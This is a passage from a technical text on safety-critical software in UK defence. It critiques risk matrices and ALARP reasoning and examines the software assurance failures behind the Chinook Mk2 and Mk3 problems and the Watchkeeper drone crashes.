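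*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an earlier edition of the American standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The small leak has negligible severity, so its risk is medium, while the large one is at least marginal, so its risk is high. But the small leak adds up to 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, about five times as much fuel as the leak with the higher rating.

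The British matrix can produce the same error. Treat its bands as yearly accident rates for one launcher, and compare two faults:

- One would kill two crew members and happens twice in a million years. It is remote and catastrophic, so it is class B. The expected toll is 4 deaths per million years.
- The other would kill one crew member and happens nine times in a million years. It is remote and critical, so it is class C. The expected toll is 9 deaths per million years.

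The team leader has to deal with the smaller risk, while the safety panel can accept the larger one. Some extra weight on severity may be deliberate, since DE&S cites HSE's view that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. But in the matrix, that weight varies with where each hazard falls within its band.

Cox also found that matrices can do worse than random guessing when severity and frequency are negatively correlated, meaning that the worst accidents are also the rarest. Competent engineering tends to produce this pattern, because designers work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. A hazard's high severity then raises its rank while its low frequency lowers it, so small differences between categories can determine which hazard ranks highest.

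The risk class also depends on how finely a team divides up its hazards. Suppose a catastrophic accident has a yearly rate of 20 in a million, which makes it class A. If the team records ten separate causes, each with a rate of 2 in a million, every entry is class B. With 100 equally likely causes, every entry is class C, although the launcher is just as dangerous. DE&S therefore wants projects to set criteria that also let them assess the combined risk of the whole system.

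Some of these faults come from careless design. According to a review in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, most of the papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some "unacceptable" red cells carried less risk than some yellow ones. Other faults come from sorting continuous quantities into a few boxes, and better colouring can't remove them. Krisper would abandon matrices and have assessors estimate a range for each quantity, then simulate the combined risk. For software the range may be very wide, but it shows the decision-maker how uncertain the estimate is, which a single matrix cell would hide.

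### What people mean by "remote"

The British matrix defines a "remote" accident as likely to happen at some time in the system's life, while the American standard defines it as unlikely but possible. The American term for an accident likely to happen sometime in an item's life is "occasional". If a British team copies "remote" from an American supplier's hazard log for a catastrophic hazard, it will record class B, although the supplier's definition is closer to the British "improbable", which is class C.

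The British words and numbers are also hard to reconcile. The top of the "remote" band is a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year. At that rate, one launcher in service for 25 years would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of the accident, which is too low to call likely. The wording makes sense only for a fleet of thousands, so a project team has to decide whether "the system" means one launcher or all of them.

*Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024) found that weather forecasters in Southeast Asia chose higher likelihood categories for events they considered more severe. This happened in every country studied, and experience with risk matrices made no difference. If safety engineers do the same, they count severity twice, once when they choose the severity column and again when they choose the likelihood row.

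*Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* surveyed how people rate likelihood and probability terms, and recommends sets of words for matrices of different sizes. Better words may help, but the layout also matters. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which matrices didn't always communicate risk better than plain text. When the underlying scale was nonlinear, people understood a matrix better if its labels showed this. Each middle band of the British matrix covers a tenfold range, which the words alone don't convey.

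Small differences in wording can also change how much development work is required. Krisper describes a scale for cars in which one category covers situations that arise a few times a year and the next covers those that arise once a month or more. A situation that arises six times a year could arguably go in either. Choosing the lower category could reduce the required safety integrity level by a grade and halve the development effort, so the developer has a reason to prefer it.

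### Why organisations keep using them

The MoD makes a modest case for risk matrices in DE&S's *System Safety Risk Management* (2019), which describes a matrix as a broad indication of a risk's significance. Teams use it to decide which risks to analyse in detail, and they refer risks in the higher classes to the duty holder, the person legally accountable for the activity. The hazard log preserves the original judgement so that later reviewers can challenge it.

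Risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) finds matrices very effective for getting quick results from a well-run workshop, but warns that inexperienced or biased people, or those with an agenda, can use them to produce misleading ratings. Experience in British defence supports this warning. *Developing and Using Risk Matrices* (Prince, 2005) reported that people there often designed and used matrices incorrectly, which led to confusion and poor safety management.

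These benefits justify using a matrix to sort a long list of hazards, but not relying on it for the worst ones. When sorting, a mistake between neighbouring classes may only change the order of work. DE&S wants teams to validate and quantify the risks in the upper part of the matrix, and expects many military systems to need quantitative assessment. The Ministry of Defence similarly considers a severity matrix unsuitable for setting safety integrity levels, except in simple, well-understood, low-risk systems. For software, following this advice requires the failure rate that teams don't have. Treating the fault as certain partly avoids this problem, provided that other safeguards exist and somebody can measure them.

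### What a risk class leaves out of ALARP

DE&S's 2019 guidance states that a risk's position on the matrix does not show whether it is ALARP. That depends on whether anyone could reasonably reduce it further. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2007), an archived procedure, included a table that treated the two separately. A tolerable risk was acceptable if the project had shown it to be ALARP and unacceptable otherwise. For example, two launchers could both have class C risks, but if a £500 switch would make one much safer, that launcher's risk is not yet ALARP.

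The classes can even point towards the wrong measure. Suppose the Army has 100 launchers, each with a crew of three, and will keep them for 20 years. An improved hatch switch would cut the rate of fatal accidents from 9 to 2 per million launcher-years, but the risk would stay in class B. The switch would prevent 0.042 deaths, so at £2 million a life and a disproportion factor of 10, the Army must spend up to £840,000 on it.

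On another fleet of the same size, a warning label would cut the rate from 11 to 9 per million. It would prevent 0.012 deaths and justify spending £240,000, but it would also move the risk from class A to class B. A manager with a target of no class A risks would favour the label, although the switch would prevent more than three times as many deaths.

DE&S's 2013 guidance suggests that a project could use risk classes in the ALARP decision by setting a different disproportion factor for each class, so that it has to spend more to reduce risks in the higher classes. The project would still need to identify the available measures and estimate how much risk each would remove.

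## Chinook helicopters whose software could not be verified

Between 1993 and 2001 the MoD took delivery of two versions of the Chinook transport helicopter without being able to show that their software was safe. It flew the first, the Mk2, under restrictions, and kept the second, the Mk3, in storage for years. These decisions seem less inconsistent when we consider what else protected the crew if the software failed.

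### The engine software of the Mk2

In 1990 the MoD placed a £143 million contract with Boeing to upgrade 32 older Chinooks to the Mk2 standard, according to *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (National Audit Office, 2000). Each of the two engines received a Full Authority Digital Electronic Control (FADEC), a computer that calculates how much fuel the engine needs. Pilots of the old version had to keep the engines matched by hand. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) describes a controller with two channels. If the primary channel fails, a reversionary channel takes over and the pilot goes back to adjusting the engine by hand.

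Boscombe Down, the MoD's aircraft test centre, was concerned about how the engine maker, Textron Lycoming, had qualified the software. In 1993 the MoD hired EDS-Scicon to check the software by static code analysis, the kind of check MALPAS performed at Sizewell B. The analysis made up about a tenth of a £1 million trials programme.

EDS-Scicon sorted the anomalies it found into four categories, and expected well-developed software to have very few or none in the most serious one. After analysing 18% of the code, it had found 21 in that category and 154 in the next. If the rest of the code was similar, the whole program contained about 117 of the most serious anomalies (21 / 0.18). The analysts stopped there because the way the program was written made it unsuitable for full verification by this method. The MoD then ended the contract, on the grounds that static analysis was Boscombe Down's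 own policy and no Defence Standard required it.

One anomaly shows why testing might not have settled the matter. The reversionary channel used the wrong type of memory address, and worked only because of an undocumented feature of its Intel chip. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) reports that EDS-Scicon feared the program could break if Intel changed how it made the chip. Tests on the existing chips would still have passed. Hawker Siddeley, which wrote the software, gave an assurance that the code behaved correctly, but EDS-Scicon was not satisfied.

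The MoD took a milder view, telling Parliament that EDS-Scicon had made 485 observations, that none was considered safety critical and that most concerned errors in the documentation (Hansard (1997)). The company responsible for the equipment's design, known as the design authority, had reviewed the anomalies and called them undesirable but no threat to airworthiness. The MoD was therefore relying on a supplier to judge criticisms of the supplier's own product. Computer Weekly told the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, that the MoD was at the time disputing Textron Lycoming's assurances in arbitration.

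### Release with restrictions

In October 1993 Boscombe Down declined to recommend the Mk2 for release because of the "unquantifiable risk associated with the unverifiable nature of the FADEC software". It considered a rewrite of the software essential, but recognised that the RAF might need the helicopters sooner, so it also proposed precautions. Sir Donald Spiers, who had the authority to release the aircraft, made these precautions mandatory in an interim release on 9 November 1993.

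Crews had to do extra checks on the system that stops an engine from running too fast. If either engine switched to its reversionary channel or behaved oddly, they had to land as soon as possible. The helicopter was limited to 18 tonnes, the most it could weigh and still fly normally on one engine. This left its load capacity 26.5% below the RAF's requirement, but 90% of operations already fell within the limit. In March 1994 the MoD relaxed the weight limit for loads slung underneath, which the crew could drop in an emergency.

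The weight limit resembles treating a software fault as certain. If the helicopter was light enough to fly on one engine, nobody needed to know how often the software would stop the other. This approach had the same weakness as the four computer channels at Sizewell B. Both engines ran the same program, so a single fault could stop both at once, whatever the helicopter weighed.

By November 1997 the RAF had recorded 70 incidents related to the engine controls. The MoD attributed 36 of them to genuine faults, including 17 in the software. It had turned down a proposal from EDS-Scicon for a limited rewrite, but shared the cost of documenting the program again so that analysts could examine it. That work finished in 1996. Textron Lycoming also updated the software, and full release followed in September 1998, nearly five years after the interim release.

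Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods* quotes the Public Accounts Committee expressing surprise that the MoD had paid for independent advice and then granted full release without following it.

### The crash on the Mull of Kintyre

On 2 June 1994 a Chinook Mk2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Two senior RAF officers found the pilots grossly negligent. Philip and colleagues recommended setting that finding aside, because RAF rules allowed such a finding only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever".

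The cause remains undetermined. The helicopter carried no flight recorder or cockpit voice recorder, and fire damaged much of the wreckage. The surviving evidence suggested that both engines were working normally. The memory of one engine controller survived and showed no faults on the last flight, but fire had destroyed the other's. The investigator found no malfunction that could have contributed to the accident, except possibly a fault in the radar altimeter. But he could not confirm that the aircraft was serviceable before impact, and Philip and colleagues stress that the lack of evidence of a malfunction did not prove there had been none.

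In 1999 the MoD told Parliament that FADEC malfunctions had caused no Chinook accidents (Hansard (1999)). For this crash, the evidence shows only that nobody found such a malfunction. The Chinook Justice Campaign still publishes internal memos about the software, including one that recommended grounding the fleet.

The 2011 review records that Boscombe Down could not support the release, and that Spiers considered all the available advice and imposed the recommended limits. It describes the transition to the Mk2 as "fraught and to some degree chaotic". The review's task was to examine the findings about the crash, and it reached no conclusion on whether Spiers should have released the helicopter.

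The uncertainty also affects what can be concluded from the fleet's later record. The MoD justified the higher weight limit in 1998 partly through statistical analysis of operating experience. If the fleet had flown 48,000 hours by then with no accidents caused by software, the 3/*n* rule would support a claim of at most one such accident in 16,000 hours. If the 1994 crash counted as one, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, or one in 10,000 hours. Neither figure is close to the aircraft certifiers' one in a billion hours, and changes to the software would make the older hours less relevant.

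### Eight helicopters that met their contract

In July 1995 the MoD decided that eight of the 14 new Chinooks it was buying should be Mk3s, an enhanced version with longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. According to the National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), the eight were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998.

The new displays did not fit in the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the MoD couldn't afford one within the programme's budget. It chose a hybrid of old dials and new screens that no other Chinook had.

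Officials expected to base the safety case on the similarity between the British and Dutch avionics, so the contract did not require anyone to analyse the software's code and documentation against UK defence standards. When the hybrid proved too different for that argument to work, the MoD had no other way to show that the flight instruments met those standards. Officials had not asked for access to the software when they ordered the helicopters, and Boeing later refused it, according to Army Technology. One of the main avionics contractors eventually offered some data, but analysing it would have been slow and expensive, and might still have failed, because the older software did not suit the required techniques.

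By December 2001 the MoD had accepted all eight helicopters, which met or exceeded the contract's requirements. Day or night, they could fly only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where the pilot could navigate by looking outside without relying on the displays. These restrictions allowed only limited flight trials.

The Mk2 could still do most of its work under its restrictions because a second engine could make up for the loss of the first. In the Mk3, the pilot's view of the ground was the main independent check on the displays. The Mk3 was meant for special operations at night, when that view is often poor, so restrictions strict enough to protect the crew also made the aircraft useless. Criticism of the Mk2's release may also have made officials more cautious.

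### Repair or conversion

The MoD first pursued Fix to Field, a project to make the Mk3s operational in their intended role, but it progressed slowly. In March 2007 the MoD cancelled it in favour of Reversion, which would convert the helicopters to the Mk2 standard for ordinary transport work. The National Audit Office's 2008 report, *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 Helicopters*, found that the MoD had made this choice quickly and without the analysis it would normally do for such a large investment. The main contract followed in December 2007.

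Reversion would deliver usable helicopters two years earlier, and the MoD badly needed them in Afghanistan. Fix to Field would have cost £85 million more, but the National Audit Office called it "well planned, technically mature, and affordable", according to FlightGlobal. If the MoD had carried out Fix to Field faster, Reversion would have been unnecessary. The first converted helicopter was not due in service until the end of 2009, eight years after delivery. The total cost, from purchase through conversion, was about £422 million, £163 million more than the original estimate.

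### The price of late evidence

Nobody has published the cost of adding a clause to the 1995 contract requiring access to the software and suitable documentation. Suppose it was £5 million. In 2004 the National Audit Office put the cost of bringing the helicopters roughly up to the standard of the existing fleet at £127 million. On those figures, the clause was worth buying if there was more than a 5 / 127 ≈ 4% chance that the comparison with the Dutch helicopters would fail. The £127 million was not only for software, but even if software accounted for a quarter of it, the threshold would be only about 16%.

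The clause wouldn't have guaranteed a good result, since EDS-Scicon had access to the Mk2's code and still couldn't verify it. But the MoD would have discovered the problem before delivery, while it still had the bargaining power to change the design, make the supplier pay for better documentation or buy something else.

The delay also changes what ALARP requires. At £2 million a life and a disproportion factor of 10, a £5 million measure is required if it prevents 0.25 deaths, equivalent to a 1 in 200 chance of a crash that kills 50 people. A £127 million measure is required only if it prevents more than six deaths, equivalent to a 1 in 8 chance of the same crash. A buyer who fails to secure evidence while it is cheap could therefore argue later that the cost of obtaining it is grossly disproportionate. To prevent this, officials need to apply the test before they sign the contract.

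### Risk moved to other helicopters

Grounding the Mk3s removed the risk from their software, but the armed forces still had to fly the missions. They were already 38% short of the battlefield helicopter lift they needed in 2004. The MoD fitted extra night-vision equipment to existing Mk2s for special operations. The National Audit Office called this "sub-optimal", and The Independent reported that it raised safety concerns among pilots. The Public Accounts Committee linked the equipment to two crashes, according to the news report *Chinooks delay 'endangers lives'*.

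Troops without a helicopter also had to travel some other way or wait. Edward Leigh, chairman of the Public Accounts Committee, said when introducing its *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) that the resulting shortage of helicopters had increased the risk to British soldiers' lives in Afghanistan.

Whether grounding the Mk3s reduced the total risk depends on a number nobody had. Suppose the eight Mk3s would have flown a total of 2,000 hours a year, and that flying the same missions in Mk2s fitted with the added equipment causes one extra crash per 50,000 hours, or 0.04 a year.

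| Crashes caused by the Mk3's software | Crashes a year if the Mk3s fly | Effect of grounding them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million hours | 0.002 | 0.038 more crashes a year |
| 1 in 50,000 hours | 0.04 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 0.2 | 0.16 fewer crashes a year |

The MoD would have needed 150,000 failure-free hours, or 75 years of flying by all eight helicopters, to show by testing alone that the software was better than the break-even rate. Code analysis could have provided some of the missing confidence, which is another reason access to the code was valuable.

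An official who approves an aircraft can easily overlook the risk to soldiers who go by road because no helicopter is available. A crash caused by the Mk3's displays would have been traced directly to the person who cleared it to fly, but a soldier's death on the road would not have been.

### The standard or the purchase

Some people in the RAF thought the software experts were too rigid. In a draft memo written days after the 1994 crash and quoted by Campaign4Change, a senior officer complained that Boscombe Down's stance contrasted sharply with the front line's efforts to bring the Mk2 into service. The objection also has some force for the Mk3, because older software that doesn't suit the approved techniques can fail the standard whether it is safe or dangerous. The MoD later allowed other kinds of evidence in Def Stan 00-56, and the University of York wrote its 2009 guidance partly in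 response to the Mk3.

The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, blamed the purchase and found that the contract delivered only 55 of the 100 elements that the MoD had called essential. For most of the other 45, the MoD had no record of why it had done nothing to obtain them. Leigh called the programme "bad decision-making to the point of irresponsibility".

The auditors have the stronger case on the Mk3. The MoD controlled both the standard and the contract and could have made them match. A more flexible standard would still have required some evidence about a cockpit that nobody else had flown, and the Dutch record provided little evidence about the parts that were different. The complaint about rigidity fits the Mk2 better, since no Defence Standard required the analysis that Boscombe Down wanted. But Boscombe Down's caution restricted the RAF fairly little, because the helicopters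 could still fly under its precautions and the weight limit affected only about one operation in ten.

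## Watchkeeper drone losses and the military duty holder

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The MoD asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to examine how it had managed the aircraft's safety. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led the MoD to change who answers for risk to life in military flying. The Army's Watchkeeper drone entered service under the new rules in February 2014. Five Watchkeepers had crashed by mid-2018, but nobody was killed.

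### Who accepts a risk to life

The Nimrod had a safety case, but BAE Systems had left about 40% of its hazards open, and the MoD accepted it anyway. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. So many people shared responsibility for airworthiness that nobody clearly owned the risk. He recommended an independent regulator and clear personal accountability. The MoD set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010 and introduced aviation duty holders, who are personally accountable for keeping risk to life ALARP and tolerable.

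There are three levels of duty holder. The delivery duty holder commands the unit or station that does the flying. The operating duty holder is a more senior commander, such as the head of Joint Helicopter Command, and the senior duty holder is the head of the Army, Navy or RAF. In general, the delivery duty holder may accept risks that a risk matrix classes as low or medium, the operating duty holder may accept high risks, and the senior duty holder may accept very high ones. At every level, the risk must also be ALARP.

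A risk is also referred upwards when the person who holds it can't reduce it enough. Suppose the commander of a drone unit learns of a software fault that only the manufacturer can fix. The commander can restrict or stop flying, but has no budget for new software. If the restrictions don't make the risk ALARP and tolerable, the commander has to stop flying and refer the problem to the operating duty holder, who may be able to find the money or may have to refer it again. The final referral is to the defence secretary. *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018), an inquiry report from the Defence Safety Authority, the MoD's internal safety regulator, says that the MoD explained to the defence secretary the risks of flying Reaper and Air Seeker without certification, and that the senior duty holder manages those risks.

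Contractors also fly military aircraft, mostly for testing. A contractor has no military duty holder, so it appoints an "accountable manager" who has the same duty to keep risk to life ALARP and tolerable. At Thales, which led the Watchkeeper programme, the accountable manager was a senior executive based at Crawley, away from the airfield.

Duty holders and accountable managers answer for risk to life. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), this covers death and injury but not damage to assets when nobody is harmed. On that definition, the loss of a drone in an empty sea is not a harm that duty holders must protect against.

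### A drone that nobody can fly by hand

Watchkeeper is about 6.5 metres long, with an 11-metre wingspan, and weighs up to 500 kilograms. It carries cameras and radar to find targets for the Army. The crew sit in a container on the ground and send commands over a data link, and an onboard computer determines how to move the control surfaces and throttle. The crew cannot take over from the computer. The Army's previous drone, the Hermes 450, had a mode that let a pilot fly it with a stick and throttle.

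The computer was therefore critical to every flight, and the MoD's programme designated its software SIL 3, the second-highest grade in IEC 61508. For a later version of the drone, Equipment Standard 2, engineers assessed the software against DO-178B, an aviation guideline, at the level for software whose failure would be hazardous. The MoD had expected Watchkeeper to enter initial service by June 2010, but it did so more than three years late, partly because of the work needed to certify the software.

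Thales won the contract in 2005, before the MAA existed, so the MoD's project team had to match old design and test reports to a standard that nobody had agreed at the start. In September 2013 the MAA gave the design "Limited Assurance", the second-lowest of four grades, and gave no assurance to some of the complex electronic hardware. Several items, including the part of the flight computer that monitors the rest, had not been rigorously and independently evaluated, and the MAA recommended that the project team make sure the duty holder understood the resulting risk. That recommendation was still open when the MoD released Watchkeeper to the Army in February 2014.

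In November 2014 the MAA still had concerns about the SIL 3 software, listing independence, assurance levels and reliance on evidence about the development process. In May 2015 it raised the hardware to Limited Assurance, but noted that it had seen no evidence that the developers had applied recognised good practice in building or checking the hardware. This finding is awkward under ALARP because inspectors look for good practice first. When the MoD later proposed to introduce parts of Equipment Standard 2 under a "Clearance with Limited Evidence", the MAA replied that this would need a waiver from the regulations.

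The Defence Safety Authority's panel concluded that the certification process played no part in the loss of WK042, but thought that missing certification left "a question mark" over how safe the drone was.

### Two false landings, 2014 and 2015

On 16 October 2014 WK031 was approaching West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. Its civilian crew came from UAV Tactical Systems, a joint venture between Thales and the Israeli firm Elbit, which had designed the aircraft. According to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*, the system registered a landing while the drone was on final approach and pitched it into the ground.

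The Army was flying Watchkeeper at Boscombe Down, where WK006 then crashed on 2 November 2015 (MoD, *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK006) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident*). The landing logic contained the same hazard as in the earlier crash, but different conditions triggered it. Both crashes were systematic failures, so every other Watchkeeper with the same software was at risk.

Investigators put a flight computer running the actual software on a simulation rig, fed it the conditions of WK031's last flight and reproduced the crash. The panel that later investigated WK042 thought that engineers might have found the hazard beforehand if they had tested the logic with different sensor inputs, failures and crew overrides. Such testing might also have revealed the second way the hazard could arise, which destroyed WK006. Rig testing was probably practicable before the first crash,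 since investigators were able to do it afterwards.

### Blocked air-speed probes: WK042

On 3 February 2017, Thales flew the Watchkeeper drone WK042 from West Wales Airport to look for icing conditions over Cardigan Bay and test a new de-icing system. The drone had flown less than 33 of its planned 6,000 hours. At 10:39 the crew received a caution that some air-speed readings no longer agreed. The response listed on their reference cards was to land as soon as possible, but the caution cleared within 14 seconds and the commander continued the flight. The drone climbed to 8,800 feet without detecting ice, met strong winds and began to descend. From about 11:05 it pitched up and down repeatedly. At 11:15 it stalled and fell into the sea.

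Water had blocked both of the drone's pitot probes. A pitot probe is a forward-facing tube, and the computer works out air speed by subtracting the pressure of the surrounding air from the pressure in the tube. If water traps the air in the tube, that pressure stays fixed while the surrounding pressure falls as the drone climbs, so the calculated speed depends on height rather than true speed. In a standard atmosphere at about 3,500 feet, a probe that becomes blocked at 60 knots will read about 75 knots after a climb of 100 feet.

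The flight software reacted to a high airspeed reading by reducing power and raising the nose. The drone slowed and climbed, which pushed the reading higher still. When the water shifted, or the software rejected the bad reading, the software registered a low speed, added power and lowered the nose. Each cycle took about 27 seconds. In the last one, the drone slowed below its stall speed of roughly 43 knots, but the software was using a much higher airspeed and did nothing to prevent the stall. By then the crew couldn't have saved the drone. In most aircraft, a pilot can survive a faulty speed reading by switching off the autopilot, levelling the wings and setting a safe level of power.

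The designers had expected a probe to block occasionally, so they fitted two of different makes. They also wrote logic to discard readings that differed too much from each other or from an estimate based on throttle, pitch, engine speed and air density. They thought it highly improbable that both probes would block together. But both flew through the same cloud, so they shared a cause of failure. The same kind of problem limited the value of the back-up at Sizewell B.

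A flight in January 2016, a year before the crash, had already produced evidence against the designers' assumption when both probes briefly gave bad readings at the same time. Engineers correctly blamed moisture, but they looked only for cases where the software had rejected bad readings, not for cases where it had failed to do so. The panel found such failures in the same data. The logic contained conditions that Thales didn't know about, so a technical note in the safety case described it incompletely. Elbit owned the design, and Thales could read the design documents but could not copy or take away some of them.

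The search for counter-evidence in Def Stan 00-56 should prevent this failure. The panel thought the engineers' analysis "only brought false confidence", and warned that wrong or incomplete information in a safety case could misinform duty holders about the risks they were accepting.

The risk assessment for the trial was also weak. It covered risk to life and the risk of losing the drone, but rated none by likelihood and severity. In several places it gave the increase in the risk of loss as "Not quantified". It counted the ice detector as a safeguard, although the detector was part of the system on trial. The trial plan set no conditions for abandoning the flight. The drone also carried a radar that the icing test didn't need, and the radar was lost with it.

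It might have been reasonably practicable to give Watchkeeper a back-up air speed calculation that did not depend on the probes, whose tubes water can block. The aircraft already made such an estimate, but used it only to check the probes' readings. The panel wrote its own program to calculate air speed from satellite positions and compass headings, and showed with Watchkeeper flight data that the approach could work.

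### A back-up on standby: WK043

Seven weeks later, on 24 March 2017, Thales lost another drone flying from the same airport. WK043 took off at 10:36 to train Royal Artillery pilots on Equipment Standard 2. Warnings began soon afterwards, and the crew sent it out over the sea to check whether they could still control it. They lost contact with it at 10:56.

Watchkeeper's flight computer has two sides, A and B, and a monitor that hands control to B if A fails. Side A failed, probably because of a faulty fuse or capacitor. The monitor could detect that B was running but not which mode it was in, so it switched control to B, which was still in standby mode and not ready to fly the drone. Each side leaves standby only when it receives a command over a data link, so a side with no link connected stays in standby.

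Built-in tests had produced two fault codes before take-off. The technical manuals didn't explain them, and maintainers had become used to accepting such codes. They took advice from an engineer by phone instead of following the official procedure, and the crew were told they could launch.

The Defence Safety Authority's panel observed that Watchkeeper's hazard logs and safety case relied on the SIL of each separate unit, with limited evidence that anyone understood how the units worked together. A SIL for the computer couldn't show whether its back-up side would be in the right mode. Suppose each side fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the other. Both then fail on one flight in a million. But if the back-up is in standby on one flight in 50, control is lost on about one flight in 50,000, twenty times as often, even though each side is as reliable as before.

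### WK050 and the later losses

On 13 June 2018 the Watchkeeper drone WK050 touched down beyond its planned landing point at West Wales Airport, but its computer did not register the landing. The system automatically aborted the landing near the end of the runway and opened the throttle, and the drone climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres from where it should have landed, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019). The MoD's report found that the drone could have completed the climb and made another approach if the pilot had not cut the engine.

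The landing logic registered a landing that hadn't happened in 2014 and missed a real one in 2018. The pilot's decision to cut the engine is understandable, since the drone was leaving the runway at low height and nobody could take over the controls, which left few other choices.

The Ministry of Defence (2019) released its report on this crash in response to a freedom of information request, but withheld some passages because disclosing a contractor's technical details would harm the contractor's commercial interests.

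More losses followed, and by November 2024 the MoD had reported or acknowledged seven, according to Janes, out of 54 drones bought. Army Technology's *Watchkeeper life ends in new wave of UK defence cuts* (2024) put the number at eight, because only 46 remained. The fleet had flown close to 4,000 hours by then, so it lost a drone every 500 to 600 hours. At that rate, hardly any would have reached their planned life of 6,000 hours.

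### Safe for people, unsafe for the drone

Flying over the sea was a sound and inexpensive precaution. It amounts to assuming that the software will fail and making sure that nobody is under the aircraft when it does. The risk to life could therefore be very low even with a crash rate that would put any airline out of business.

Suppose the Army flies 500 hours a year and loses one drone a year, close to the actual rate. Engineers propose a £2 million simulation rig and test programme that would halve crashes for ten years, saving five drones. If a life is valued at the usual £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the most ALARP requires the Army to spend depends on where the drones fly.

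| Flying area | Chance that a crash kills someone | Deaths prevented in ten years | Limit on required spending | Must the Army pay £2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00005 | £1,000 | No |
| Farmland | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 | £100,000 | No |
| Town | 1 in 20 | 0.25 | £5 million | Yes |

If the Army flew its drones over the sea, it could reject the rig and correctly say that the risk to life was ALARP, even if it understood them so poorly that it lost one every year. If each drone is worth £5 million, rejecting the rig would also waste £23 million.

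HSE's rules can avoid this odd result because they subtract a measure's savings from its cost. If the drones saved count as savings, the rig more than pays for itself and the Army must buy it even for flights over the sea. But this works only if the person who decides on the rig also benefits from the savings. In Thales's trials, the company's accountable manager owned the risk to life, while the MoD bore the risk to the equipment as long as Thales stayed within the limits of its flight permit. The manager could meet the legal duty by keeping people out of the way, and the MoD would bear the loss if the drone then crashed.

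The MoD therefore needed someone to look after the drone, but nobody there was well placed to do so. The project team reviewed the technical evidence for the permit, but it had no aircrew qualified in flight testing, and the rules didn't require any to take part. The panel on WK042 found that the way Thales conducted and supervised the trial had made the crash more likely. It recommended that independent test specialists join future trials. It also wanted testing to put the drones at as little risk as possible, so that any risk was "both tolerable and ALARP to the MOD". This applies ALARP to equipment as well as people, which the 1974 Act doesn't require. It makes sense as a management rule, because someone would have to justify each "Not quantified".

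The narrow definition of risk also left the investigators with less evidence. In 2012 the project team justified leaving out a sonic beacon, which would have helped searchers find a drone on the seabed, mainly by arguing that it didn't affect safety because the crew were on the ground. Searchers never found WK042's flight computer, which stored sensor data up to 20 times a second. The panel had to work from the ground station's recording, which had four readings a second and no data from the individual sensors. The MoD paused flying while people tried to understand what had happened. Losing an occasional test drone at sea can be a cheap way to learn about a design, but only if someone recovers the data.

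Landing is harder to make safe by flying over the sea, because people may be near the runway. Three of the first five losses happened during landing. The same software fault could have killed people if WK050 had come down at the school instead of the tree. The absence of deaths is weak evidence about how likely that was, since even eight crashes without a death can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that about 30% of such crashes would be fatal.

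The Army also bought Watchkeeper to observe battlefields on land. An ALARP argument that depends on flying over empty sea no longer holds once the drone crosses the coast. A new argument needs either an equally effective restriction or better knowledge of how often the drone will crash and why. The MoD could have gained much of that knowledge from its test flights.

### Official criticism and retirement

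The head of the Defence Safety Authority ordered the inquiries and repeated much of his criticism from one to the next. Commenting on WK043, he wrote that the design organisation and the MoD didn't fully understand how Watchkeeper worked, hadn't made the most of simulation or flight data, and had given crews a disproportionately complicated system. The WK042 crew had 265 pages of reference cards, compared with 80 for the Army's Wildcat helicopter, and warnings came faster than they could acknowledge them. The inquiry into WK043 alone made 38 recommendations.

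The MoD told Forces News that it and Thales acknowledged the findings, had already acted on some of the problems and were considering every recommendation. Thales said it had dealt with the vast majority. Its spokesman added that drones like Watchkeeper exist to keep service people out of hostile environments. This is the best argument for tolerating some losses. A crewed aircraft that crashed every 500 hours would have killed people, and a commander might reasonably accept a high rate of drone losses in war to avoid those deaths. The argument is weaker for test and training flights in Wales, where the alternative to losing a drone was usually more work on the ground.

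In November 2024 the defence secretary, John Healey, announced that the Army would retire Watchkeeper from March 2025, according to UK Parliament. He cited its age rather than safety, calling it "a 14-year-old army drone which technology has overtaken", as quoted in UK Defence Journal's *Army's ageing Watchkeeper drone to stay in service to 2027*. By 2023 the programme had cost £1.35 billion, up from £700 million.

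The MoD has since postponed the retirement to March 2027 while it waits for a replacement. Defence minister Pollard put the cost of the two extra years at about £95.7 million in *Watchkeeper WK450* (2026). According to Joint Forces News' *Tekever AR5 UAS to Replace British Army Watchkeeper* (2026), the MoD chose the AR5, made by the Portuguese firm Tekever, in July 2026 and plans to order six initially.

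## Railway signalling and train control software

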